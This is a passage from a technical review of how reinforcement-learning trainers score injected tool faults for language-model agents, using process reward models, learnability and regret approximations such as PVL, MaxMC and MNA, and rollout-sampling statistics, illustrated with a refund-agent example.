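The trainer also has to restore the environment before each continuation, which is impossible if the agent has sent a real email. This is easier in a simulated environment, but not always simple. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 80 situations in which an agent operating a phone had just made a mistake. Replaying the recorded actions worked for 65 of them, and the other 15 needed a saved snapshot of the device.

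### AgentPRM's promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train one model to predict both value and progress. They call the predicted chance of success after an action its promise, which is Q. Progress is the change in promise from one action to the next. If M is the model's prediction and Q̂ is the label, the loss at step t is:

loss = ½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

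The first term trains promise and the second trains progress, with β = 1 in the experiments. The progress term is meant to account for useful steps that temporarily take the agent away from its goal. For example, an agent may have to leave a page and log in before it can post a comment.

Xi and colleagues avoid sampling continuations from every step. They collect complete rollouts and build each label from the model's own predictions for later steps, a method known as temporal-difference learning. The last step gets the actual outcome as its label. For earlier steps, leaving out a discount factor:

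Q̂_t = M_{t−1} + δ_t + 0.95 δ_{t+1} + 0.95² δ_{t+2} + …

Each δ is the change in predicted success at that step plus any reward received there, which is zero until the last step. A late success or failure therefore affects the scores of earlier steps, with less weight the further back they are.

Sampling continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens as producing these labels on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world. When a PRM trained on these labels guided a search over possible actions, the agent completed 76.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 70.5% for a PRM trained on sampled continuations. However, none of the tasks had injected faults, and the formula for progress assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is not true when faults are injected randomly.

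### Scores from the agent's own probabilities

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get a step score without labels or a separate PRM. They compare the agent with its reference model, an earlier version from before reinforcement learning. Their score, which they call progress advantage, is:

A(s, a) = β log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here π* and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained agent and the reference model give to action a in situation s. The formula follows from a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards success but penalises the agent for moving away from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under that objective multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp[(Q − V)/β]. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the advantage, Q − V. Earlier work interpreted the same ratio as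 the reward itself, which is right only if the environment is predictable. The advantage interpretation also holds when tool responses are random, because Q averages over the possible responses.

The trainer only has to run both models over a finished rollout and combine the token scores in each step. But the formula gives Q − V, not V itself. The timeout message is not an action, so it gets no score, and the trainer can't measure how much damage the fault did.

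Oh and colleagues tested whether the scores predict success on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing). Across four agents, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and from 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, did better on retail tasks for three of the four agents, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The airline set has only 50 tasks. The researchers also chose the best way of combining token scores for each test, which somewhat inflates the results, but they report that using one fixed way throughout still beat the other baselines.

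The theory assumes that the agent is close to the best policy for its training objective. That probably isn't true when an agent handles a lost confirmation and has never encountered one before. If its training rewarded quick retries, the ratio could even favour the second payment. Progress advantage is therefore least reliable on the new faults that a trainer most wants to score.

### Grading against a rubric

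A trainer can also ask a general-purpose language model to grade the agent against written criteria. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains programming agents, uses a weighted sum:

score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_Kq_K

Each q, between 0 and 1, measures how well the rollout meets one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. SWE-TRACE grades the completed rollout as a whole. A trainer who wants a step-level recovery signal would have to apply criteria such as "checks the account before paying again" to the steps after the fault.

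Some graders learn from pairs of better and worse answers instead. Training usually minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(score of the better − score of the worse), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scores can rank two responses to the same fault but can't be used to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed.

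A rubric makes the trainer's standards visible, but Liu and colleagues warn that a missing criterion can make the grade misleading even when the written feedback reads well. The grader can also miss the same things as the final evaluation. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) raise this concern about long agent tasks in general, where training and evaluation signals may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

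### Reading a fault from the value estimate

A trainer can measure a fault's effect by estimating the value just before the faulted call, just after its result arrives, and after the agent responds. The drop from the first estimate to the second is the damage done by the fault, and the change from the second to the third is how much the agent regains or loses further.

Suppose the refund agent checks the account after half of its timeouts and pays again after the other half. These invented values are accurate for that agent:

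| Point in the rollout | V | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment call | 0.90 | |
| After the timeout | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| After the agent opens the account and finds the refund | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| After the agent pays again instead | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The last value is not zero because the agent sometimes notices the extra refund and reverses it. The drop of 0.40 is the same comparison as subtracting the clean runs, but within a single rollout.

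The average amount regained, however, carries no information about the fault. The value at the timeout is already the average over everything the agent might do next, so gains and losses cancel across many rollouts, here as +0.40 and −0.40. The spread of these changes matters because if every response led to the same value, the agent's choice after the fault would not affect its success.

AgentPRM's progress score is wrong here because it compares each action with the previous action and ignores the timeout between them. Checking the account has a promise of 0.90, the same as the earlier payment call, so the agent gets no credit for a full recovery. Paying again scores −0.80, but the timeout caused half of that drop. The trainer can fix this by subtracting the value after the timeout instead of the previous action's promise.

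Lim and colleagues measured something close to these two changes with real rollouts. They started phone agents either just before or just after another agent's first mistake. Starting before the mistake raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points when the mistake came after at most three steps, but by only 3.4 points when it came after seven or more. They also made the agents continue after a single recovery action taken from either a successful or a failed rollout. After late mistakes, the success rate was 5.9 points higher with the action from the successful rollout, but after early mistakes the choice of action made no clear difference. Injected faults may do more damage than these mistakes did, but if typical changes are this small, an error of 0.1 in the value estimate would hide them.

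### How accurate PRMs are on tool-using agents

Benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can judge single steps, but only *AndroidFlux* isolates the choice of a recovery action.

| Benchmark | What the scorer has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentProcessBench* | Label each step +1, 0 or −1 | 81.6% for the best of 20 models |
| *AgentProcessBench* | Find the first mistake, if any | 65.8% for the same model |
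| Traverse | Find the first mistake in a long failed rollout | At most 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in command-line tasks |
| *ToolPRMBench* | Pick the better of two actions | Many open models and general PRMs below 55% |
| *AndroidFlux* | Pick the better action after a mistake | At most 49% for trained reward models, 50% to 60% for agents' own probabilities |

The 81.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a scorer that marked every step +1 would be right about 63% of the time, by a rough calculation from Fan and colleagues' statistics. The models they examined most closely did lean towards approving steps.

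Rahman and colleagues built Traverse from rollouts averaging around 30 steps, longer than most in *AgentProcessBench*, and found that accuracy fell further as rollouts grew. Their six judges included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so newer models may do better. Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the judges, despite being much smaller. Using Scout to choose among finished attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%.

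Specialised training also helped on *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which contains 984 pairs of a correct and an incorrect action. PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing did little better than guessing, while models of 4 billion parameters trained on tool use did much better. Two of the three specialised models lost 20.4% and 13.6% of their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but the third, trained with reinforcement learning, had no similar drop. The history before each pair contains no mistakes, so a high score would not show that a PRM can judge recovery.

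*AndroidFlux* gives the scorer two possible next actions from the same situation. Lim and colleagues decided which was better by having a panel of twelve agents continue from each. Of the 100 pairs, 72 follow a mistake. Two reward models that ranked ordinary phone actions correctly in 90% and 92% of cases were correct on only 44% and 49% of those 72 pairs. Ranking the actions by the probability a specialised phone agent assigned them worked slightly better, at 57% to 60%.

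With 72 pairs, the standard error is about 6 points, so even 60% is not far from guessing. Some labels are probably wrong too, because Lim and colleagues accepted gaps as small as two successes among twelve agents, and two equally good actions can easily differ by that much. They also report that at least one of five agents ranked the pair correctly in 82 of the 100 cases, and suggest combining the scorers. But five random guesses would include a correct one 97% of the time, so this figure is no evidence that the agents complement each other.

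A weak scorer may still be useful for training. Lim and colleagues used a similar reward model, which ranked 49% of all their pairs correctly, to train a small agent on situations just after a mistake. The agent's recovery rate rose from 21.5% to 30.8%, although its success rate from a clean start fell slightly.

### Why steps after a fault are hard to score

PRMs are trained on few recoveries. In Rahman and colleagues' software rollouts, only 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, so a PRM can be accurate on average but inaccurate on the steps that follow a mistake. Adding errors to the training data doesn't necessarily solve this. The reward models that failed on *AndroidFlux* had been trained on successful rollouts with artificial errors inserted. Such data shows what a wrong action looks like, but Lim and colleagues conclude that it doesn't teach a model what to do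 next.

The right response to a fault is often a diagnostic read, such as opening the refund agent's account, which changes nothing and can look like wasted time. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, such a step earns +1 if it clearly reduces uncertainty and 0 if it adds little. Neutral steps were the hardest for their models to label and were often marked as positive. A trainer can write grading instructions that account for this. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), for instance, instructs its error detector that an action that seems wrong by itself may be right in context. Grouping steps by subgoal can also help. In an example from *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), an agent looks for a browser setting and never turns it on, but the grader still gives it credit for backing out of a wrong page. In another example, the grader errs because it can't reliably tell which of two dates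 on the screen is later.

Quiet faults mislead the scorer as well as the agent. When a booking tool falsely confirms a change, the PRM receives the same confirmation as input, which gives no basis for a lower estimate. If the agent later reads the reservation and discovers the error, the estimate falls then, and the progress score penalises the step that exposed the fault. With correctness labels, relying on the false confirmation is not an error under Rahman and colleagues' definition if the agent had no evidence against it, even though the task is now likely to fail.

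Even after a loud fault, it can be unclear what happened. Suppose the payment went through before half of the refund agent's timeouts but not before the rest. If the agent pays again without checking, its true chance of success is 0.10 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. A PRM that receives only the agent's messages can't distinguish the two cases, so its best estimate for both is 0.50.

The trainer knows which case it is because it placed the fault. Adding the private record of the fault to the PRM's input, both in training and in use, would let a value estimate fall when the damage occurs instead of when the agent discovers it. The same record could distort a correctness score, which should depend only on what the agent could have known.

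## Turning step scores into a score for a fault

A step score rates what the agent did, but a fault score has to rate what the agent would learn from training on the fault. A refund agent that checks the account after every timeout gets the highest step scores, and one that pays twice every time gets the lowest, but both produce zero-variance groups, so neither learns anything from the fault. Picking the faults with the highest or lowest average step score will therefore often select useless ones. Several formulas are designed to select more useful faults, and most of the evidence on them comes from mazes, puzzles and simulated robots.

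### Learnability from an average value estimate

The simplest formula keeps learnability, p(1−p), but replaces the counted pass rate with a predicted one. The trainer runs the fault a few times, reads the value estimate V at the same point in each rollout, and averages the readings to estimate p. Outside language models, *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), which derived the p(1−p) rule, also approximates p with the agent's own value function, as Rutherford and colleagues note.

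An injected fault's learnability score depends on where the trainer reads V. Before the payment call, V is 0.90 whichever fault comes next, so every fault would get the same learnability of 0.09. Just after the timeout, V is 0.50, which gives the correct learnability of 0.25, but only if the model can predict how this particular agent will react. After the agent's response, V is 0.90 or 0.10. The model then only has to evaluate the situation the agent has reached, which is easier, but the average over rollouts is noisier. If there are only two rollouts and the agent happens to check the account in both, the estimate of p is 0.90 and the learnability is again 0.09.

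The trainer also has to average V across rollouts before applying p(1−p). Averaging V(1−V) across rollouts instead gives 0.09 after the refund agent's response, because V(1−V) is 0.09 whether V is 0.90 or 0.10.

### Why the spread of V is not learnability

Learnability is the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome, so it is tempting to measure the variance of V across rollouts and call that learnability. The law of total variance shows what this leaves out. For an accurate V, read at any fixed point in the rollout:

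p(1−p) = Var(V) + E[V(1−V)]

The first term is the part of the outcome's variance that events up to that point have already settled. The second is the average uncertainty that remains. In the refund example, the total stays the same while the split changes:

| Point in the rollout | V | Var(V) | E[V(1−V)] | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the timeout | 0.50 in every rollout | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
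| After the agent's response | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| At the end | 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

For another fault, the first response matters less, and V is afterwards 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. The variance of V is 0.09, but p is still 0.5 and learnability is still 0.25. If the first response instead settles the outcome completely and the agent passes a fifth of the time, V is afterwards 1 or 0, and both its variance and the learnability are 0.16. Of these two faults, ranking by the variance of V puts the one with the lower pass rate first, while ranking by learnability puts it second.

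The variance of V is a poor stand-in for learnability because a good step-level signal varies little between rollouts. This low noise makes the two easy to confuse, and it also means that a few readings are enough to estimate p (the next section calculates how few). Just after the timeout, for example, a single accurate reading gives p exactly, and the variance of V is zero.

The variance of V can still reveal when a fault adds nothing to the task, which p(1−p) alone does not. After the refund agent's response, the variance of V is 0.16 out of the outcome's total variance of 0.25, so the first response accounts for 64% of it. In a task that the agent passes half the time even on clean runs, a harmless fault would also have a learnability of 0.25, but V would have almost no variance right after the response.

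### Using the spread of process scores anyway

Some trainers reward the agent for its steps as well as its final result. The rewards are then continuous, and group comparison uses their spread. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a score of this kind on language models in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, but for reasoning problems and without injected faults.

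Their main method, Generalizable Predictive Prompt Selection (GPS), trains a small 20-million-parameter model to predict how often the language model will solve each problem. The predictor receives a numerical summary of the problem's text and the results of recent training batches, so it can rate problems the language model has never attempted. GPS then picks problems with a predicted success rate near 0.5, while keeping each batch varied. On mathematics problems and Countdown, a number puzzle, GPS performed about as well as a method that tests candidates with real rollouts, but used only 31% to 34% as many rollouts. This suggests that a predicted p can be good enough to select training problems.

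Qu and colleagues point out that continuous rewards have no standard target to replace 0.5. They changed the predictor's target from the success rate to the variance of the rewards across rollouts, then picked the problems with the highest predicted variance. With pass-or-fail rewards, this reduces to picking problems with p = 0.5. On Countdown with PRIME, a training method that supplies continuous process rewards, selection by variance consistently beat picking problems at random. They call the study preliminary, and they did not compare this method with selection by final success, so the study does not show which works better.

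This success is consistent with the variance decomposition. If process scores are part of the training reward, their spread describes what the agent will be trained on. If the trainer rewards only final success and uses process scores just to choose faults, the relevant variance is p(1−p).

Even then, a large spread can be misleading. Random error in a PRM adds to the spread, so the faults that the PRM judges most erratically rank highest. An error with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the variance, as much as the real variation in the 0.2-or-0.8 example. Very poor performance can also produce a large spread. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extended learnability to games with continuous scores, and in several games, levels where the agent did very badly had a high variance of returns. Something similar could happen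 if a PRM's scores are added up over a rollout and the agent flounders for five steps in one attempt and fifty in the next.

Their correction multiplies the standard deviation of a level's returns by a bell curve centred on the average return over all levels:

score = σ(level) × N(mean return on the level; mean over all levels, variance over all levels)

The formula is a bell curve centred on the typical return in the collection, so levels with unusually high or low returns score less. Agents trained with this score outperformed the previous best method on Craftax, a complex survival game. The moving centre is a drawback when scoring faults. If the agent already handles most of the candidates, the highest scores go to faults it has nearly mastered.

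*Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* also includes the option of dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which makes the score independent of reward scale. With pass-or-fail rewards, however, this ratio is √((1−p)/p), where p is the probability of passing. The ratio is 1 at p = 0.5 and 7 at p = 0.02, so faults that the agent almost never survives score far above the rest.

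### Scores based on errors in the value estimate

Researchers who generate levels for games and robots usually aim for high regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best achievable return. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible agent for each level, so they approximate it with the value function that many reinforcement learning methods train alongside the agent. The two most common approximations are positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC).

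PVL measures how much better a rollout goes than V predicted:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …, 0)

T is the number of steps and δ is, as before, the change in predicted value at a step plus any reward received there. The discount factor γ and the weight λ, both at most 1, reduce the influence of later steps. If both are 1 and the only reward is 1 for passing, the sum inside the brackets is the final result minus V at step t. A passing rollout then contributes 1 − V at each step, and a failing one contributes nothing.

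MaxMC compares V with the best return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

With pass-or-fail rewards, R_max is 1 after a single pass. If V is accurate, the score is then about 1−p, which equals the regret if a perfect agent would always pass.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, proposed a third approximation, maximised negative advantage (MNA). Their derivation assumes a deterministic environment, where the same actions always lead to the same situation. Suppose that V is 0.3 at the start of a rollout and rises to 0.8 halfway through. A better agent could repeat the actions that led to the halfway point and then carry on as the current agent does, so a success rate of at least 0.8 is achievable. The current agent's rate is 0.3, so the regret is at least 0.5. In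 general, if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting:

regret ≥ max_t V(s_t) − V(s_0)

This holds only if V is accurate. A learned V may be too high somewhere along the rollout, which would inflate the maximum. Mead and colleagues therefore look for the maximum within a limited number of steps, n, and measure the agent's own performance by the value at the end of that window:

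G_t(n) = max(V(s_t), …, V(s_{t+n})) − V(s_{t+n})

G is the fall from the highest value in the window to the last value. MNA averages these falls over windows of different lengths, with weights that shrink as n grows, and then over all steps of the rollout. MNA rises when a rollout goes worse than it could have, such as when the refund agent pays again and V falls from 0.50 to 0.10. PVL sets these shortfalls to zero.

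A simple calculation shows how these scores behave with a good and a bad V. It sets γ and λ to 1, counts only the steps from the fault onwards, and assumes at least one pass. In the third column, V is a constant v, so it doesn't distinguish between faults.

| Fault score | With an accurate V | With the same V = v for every fault | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability from the average V | p(1−p) | v(1−v) | 0.25 |
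| PVL | Average of V(1−V) over the steps | p(1−v) | 0.17 |
| MaxMC | About 1−p | 1−v | 0.50 |
| MNA | At least the average of V(1−V) | (1−p)v | 0.18 |

If V is accurate, PVL is the average over steps of the second term of the variance decomposition. That term starts at full learnability and shrinks as the outcome becomes clear, so PVL gives extra weight to faults whose outcome stays uncertain for longer. MaxMC gives its highest scores to the hardest faults that the agent has survived at least once.

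When the value estimate V is poor, PVL becomes proportional to the pass rate p, so a mastered fault (p = 1) scores twice as much as one with p = 0.5. MNA becomes proportional to the failure rate. Both scores are then just rescaled counts of final results, so using them saves no rollouts. MaxMC gives the same score to every fault the agent has recovered from at least once.

Even exact regret can be a misleading score for a fault. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can stagnate when it keeps returning to levels whose regret the agent can't reduce. A comparable fault would be a lost payment confirmation when the agent has no account to check. An agent that knew whether the payment had gone through would always act correctly, but the real agent can't find out, so its regret stays high however long it trains.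 Learnability also stays high if the agent guesses and is right half the time.

### The 2024 test on robot navigation

*No Regrets*, by Rutherford and colleagues, introduced learnability for choosing levels and provides the closest direct test of whether such scores find learnable tasks. The test used a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a wall and senses only its surroundings. Rutherford and colleagues ran the best agent trained with MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, evenly divided into ten bins by success rate. They then ran ten copies of the agent on these levels for 512 steps each and compared the average scores with the success rates.

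MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with the success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much between levels that many solved ones scored as high as the learnable ones. The levels these scores selected during training show the consequence. Those chosen by PVL had a mean learnability of 0.01 and a mean success rate of 85%. With MaxMC, the figures were 0.02 and 84%. Selecting directly by learnability gave 0.22 and 59%. The random levels from which that method selected also had a mean learnability of 0.01, so PVL's choices were apparently no more learnable than random ones. (Each method trained its own agent, which makes the comparison approximate.)

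Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor value estimates, because a robot that sees so little can't tell how likely it is to succeed. This is a hypothesis, but the calculation above supports it, since a V that can't distinguish levels turns PVL into a measure of success. *Return Dispersion* describes a related problem in video games. When different levels look alike to the agent, V blends their values, and scores based on its errors become less reliable. Selecting levels by the size of those errors still improved agents considerably on Procgen, a set of video games, so a score can help training without measuring learnability well.

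Further experiments suggest that the problem was the scores rather than the training methods around them. Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved the established methods, and putting PVL into the new method made it worse. Regret itself also worked on robot navigation when Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it properly, as 1−p on levels they knew to be solvable. It was the only alternative to match learnability. Without that restriction, the same score performed poorly because it selected impossible levels.

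The exact shape of the learnability curve mattered less. One variant gave the same score to every level that the agent sometimes but not always solved. It did less well than p(1−p) but still beat the established methods on robot navigation and on XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds with varying rules. On robot navigation, a curve that peaked at p = 0.6 did slightly better than one that peaked at 0.5, while one that peaked at 0.99 did badly. A step-level signal could therefore be useful even if it only identified the faults that the agent sometimes but not always recovers from.

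Anyone who repeats the test on faults should copy the even bins, because most random levels were either very easy or very hard for the trained agent and would otherwise have dominated the result. The study's plots give each score's correlation with the success rate p, which can be misleading by itself. With even bins, a perfect measure of learnability would have a correlation of about zero, because it rises until p = 0.5 and then falls by the same amount. The trainer should also correlate the scores with p(1−p) and look at the plot.

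### The reply from maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues accept that PVL and MaxMC favour levels that the agent already solves, but they try to approximate regret better instead of abandoning it. They trained agents on ordinary mazes, on mazes where a locked door may block the way to the goal, and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) keeps the highest-scoring random levels and trains on them again. ACCEL does this too, and also creates new levels by making small changes to the ones it keeps. The table gives the share of unseen test levels that the agents solved, averaged over eight training runs.

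| How the levels were chosen | Mazes | Mazes with a key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Directly measured learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

MNA had its largest advantage in the mazes with a key. Only a few of the random levels in these mazes force the agent to fetch the key, and those are the levels it most needs to practise. MNA also beat directly measured learnability by 16 to 22 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the final outcome alone may give too little information when a rare feature makes some levels much harder. These results are the best evidence so far that a score built from single steps can choose training tasks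 better than final success does. They could matter for faults, because an important fault may also change the outcome in only a few of the tasks where the trainer injects it.

MNA did less well in Sokoban, where it only tied with MaxMC under PLR and was far behind it under ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are hard. Mead and colleagues suspect that MaxMC works better when hard levels make up a large share of the levels that score above zero. A trainer usually won't know in advance which of these situations a collection of faults resembles.

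Their experiments compare the trained agents but do not repeat the 2024 test, so it is unclear whether MNA ranks levels by learnability or helps for some other reason. Learnability may also be the wrong target in some environments. In mazes, where Monette and colleagues could calculate regret exactly, training on regret produced agents that did best on their own worst levels. But on XLand-Minigrid, their method improved on earlier work only when it used learnability.

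Mead and colleagues also say that MNA needs significantly fewer rollouts than measuring success rates, but they don't say how many rollouts each score requires.

MNA's typical error is to give an impossible level a high score. This happens when V is too high at first, because MNA counts the later fall as a missed opportunity. The same would happen with an impossible fault. Suppose the payment tool goes down permanently, no other tool can issue the refund, and only a completed refund counts as a pass. V is 0.90 before the call and drops to zero when the agent learns that the tool is gone. MNA counts the drop as 0.90 of lost success, although no agent could have done better.

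To prevent this, Mead and colleagues multiply the score by zero if the agent has never solved the level:

MNA score = average fall × C, where C = 0 if the agent has never solved the level and C = 1 otherwise

The rule means MNA still depends on final success. A usable fault whose first rollouts all fail would score zero until one passes, no matter what the steps looked like. A later section covers how a trainer should handle such faults.

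### What carries over to language-model agents

The formulas carry over easily, since each needs only a value estimate, V, at every step and a final result. The trainer can treat each tool call as a step. Getting a usable V is harder. In robot navigation and mazes, the training method already produces V, but GRPO has no value function, so a trainer who uses it needs a separate PRM that predicts success. The PRM has to predict the current agent's success, because a PRM trained on a stronger agent would make hard faults look easy.

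The conditions that probably undermined PVL and MaxMC in 2024 are at least as common with tool-using agents. The robot could not see behind walls, and an agent can't see whether a payment went through or whether a tool returned a stale value. For a quiet fault, V may be the same as in a clean run until the last step. The fault will then score high on PVL if the agent usually passes anyway, and high on MNA if it usually fails. The trainer can avoid this by adding the private record of the fault to the PRM's input, an option the robot researchers did not use.

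MNA's assumption of a deterministic environment holds in a simulated shop where the fault fires at a fixed call. It doesn't hold on live websites or when tools fail at random. If a call has a 50% chance of timing out, V may rise to 0.90 because the call happened to work, and a better agent could not count on repeating that. (The agent's own randomness is not a problem, because the argument only requires that the same actions have the same effects.)

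When computing MaxMC, the trainer should take the best return, R_max, only from passes under the same fault. Clean runs are already available, but passing a task without the fault doesn't show that anyone can pass it with the fault in place, so using them would give impossible faults the highest scores. Alternatively, the trainer can design the fault so that the task is guaranteed to remain solvable, much as He and colleagues did in SSCBench. This guarantee would also partly serve the purpose of the never-solved rule.

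Another extension from the research on game levels looks less promising for faults. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) argues that PVL covers only one part of regret, the error in the value estimate, and adds a second term for how badly a model predicts what happens next. In a tool-using agent, that term would measure how surprising the tool's response is. Injected faults are surprising by design, so a meaningless error message could get a high score without teaching the agent anything.

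*TRACED* also estimates how much training on one task helps with others, which is closer to the purpose of a fault score. After training on a task, it records how much the estimated regret of the other tasks in the next round falls, and it prioritizes tasks followed by large falls. In mazes, the two additions together raised the average share of test levels solved by 22% compared with ACCEL after the same number of updates, and took 6% more time. For faults, the equivalent would be to train on one lost confirmation and see whether the agent handles others better. But a language-model trainer usually updates on many faults at once, so it would be hard to tell which of them caused an improvement.

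For a trainer who rewards final success, the average value estimate is the safest starting point, because it estimates p directly and its errors are easy to check. The trainer can use full rollouts to measure the pass rates of a few dozen faults, spread across the range from 0 to 1, and compare the predicted learnability with the measured one. The trainer can test PVL, MaxMC and MNA the same way on the same rollouts, with almost no extra computation.

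## How many full rollouts a step-level signal saves

A trainer can save rollouts with a step-level signal in two ways. Replacement averages the value estimate V over short rollouts and never finishes them. Correction reads the signal in many short rollouts and finishes a few of them to measure its errors. Replacement saves much more, but any systematic error in V carries over into the fault's score, whereas correction removes that error.

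### Replacing final success with V

Suppose a fault has a true pass rate of 0.5. After the agent's response, an accurate V would be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, but the PRM is too optimistic by 0.1 and returns 0.3 or 0.9. Averaged over n rollouts, V has a variance of 0.09/n and a bias of 0.1. The observed pass rate has a larger variance, 0.25/n, but no bias. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

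squared error of V = 0.09/n + 0.01

squared error of final success = 0.25/n

The two errors are equal when 0.16/n = 0.01, so n = 16. V is more accurate than final success with fewer than 16 rollouts, and less accurate with more. The table gives the square roots of these errors, which are on the same scale as p.

| Rollouts | Typical error of final success | Typical error of V |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
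| 8 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In general, the break-even number of rollouts is:

n = (variance of the outcome − variance of V) / bias²

The bias in V matters most because it is squared. The break-even point is 16 rollouts if V is off by 0.1, 64 if it is off by 0.05, and 4 if it is off by 0.2.

The comparison so far gives both methods the same number of rollouts, but the rollouts that supply V can stop early. If reaching the agent's response takes a fifth of a full rollout, B full rollouts use as much compute as 5B short ones, and V's squared error becomes 0.018/B + 0.01. The break-even budget is then 0.232/0.01, or about 23 full rollouts. Running still more short rollouts doesn't help much, because V's bias of 0.1 keeps its squared error from falling below 0.01, which 25 full rollouts match (0.25/25 = 0.01).

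A bias that is the same for every fault doesn't change how the faults rank by pass rate, but it can change how they rank by learnability. Faults with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 both have a learnability of 0.09. If V is too high by 0.1 for both, the first appears to have a learnability of 0.16, and the second appears to be mastered, with a learnability of 0.

The bias will usually differ between faults, and it can do so even when the signal has a high rate of agreement with the true verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a language model grading another model can agree with the true verdict 90% of the time and still get that model's success rate wrong by 10 percentage points in either direction. Two models up to 20 points apart could therefore be ranked in the wrong order, and the same arithmetic applies to two faults.

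In one of their examples, GPT-4 graded a series of artificially improved models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It answered 84% of the questions correctly but ranked the models badly, because it marked them down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A PRM that is weaker than the agent could similarly score good recoveries as errors.

### Correcting the signal with a few full rollouts

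For correction, the trainer runs N short rollouts, reads a signal S in each, and picks n of them at random to finish. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling and call S a control variate. The estimated pass rate is:

estimate = pass rate of the n finished rollouts + β × (mean of S over all N − mean of S over the n finished)

Suppose V averages 0.50 over 160 short rollouts. The trainer finishes 60 of them, and those 60 have an average V of 0.54 and a pass rate of 0.55. The finished rollouts were slightly luckier than the rest, so with β = 1 the estimate falls from 0.55 to 0.51. If V were 0.1 too high everywhere, both averages of V would rise by 0.1 and the estimate would stay the same.

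The variance follows from splitting each outcome Y (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) into a part that the signal predicts and a remainder:

Y = constant + βS + e

With β = Cov(Y, S)/Var(S), the remainder e is uncorrelated with S. If ρ is the correlation between S and Y, the predicted part accounts for a share ρ² of the outcome's variance and e for the other 1 − ρ². The trainer averages the predicted part over all N rollouts, but can average e only over the n finished ones. The variance of the estimate is therefore:

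variance = p(1−p) × [(1−ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

Even with unlimited short rollouts, the trainer needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the full rollouts. Matching the precision of 100 full rollouts takes at least 36 full rollouts if ρ = 0.8 and at least 75 if ρ = 0.5.

For an accurate V, ρ² is the share of the outcome's variance that is determined by the time the trainer reads V. After the refund agent's response, that share is 64%, so ρ = 0.8. Just after the timeout, the share is zero because V is the same in every rollout. A reading at that point is ideal for replacement but useless for correction, which requires a signal that varies with the outcome.

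Prediction-powered inference (2023) uses the same idea to combine a few true labels with many machine predictions. Its simplest form sets β to 1, which is right when V is accurate. When the correlation is weak, however, Dorner and colleagues note that this can be less precise than ignoring the signal. A later version chooses β from the data and has the variance given by the formula above. Five or ten finished rollouts are too few to estimate β well, so a trainer should estimate it from many faults of the same type.

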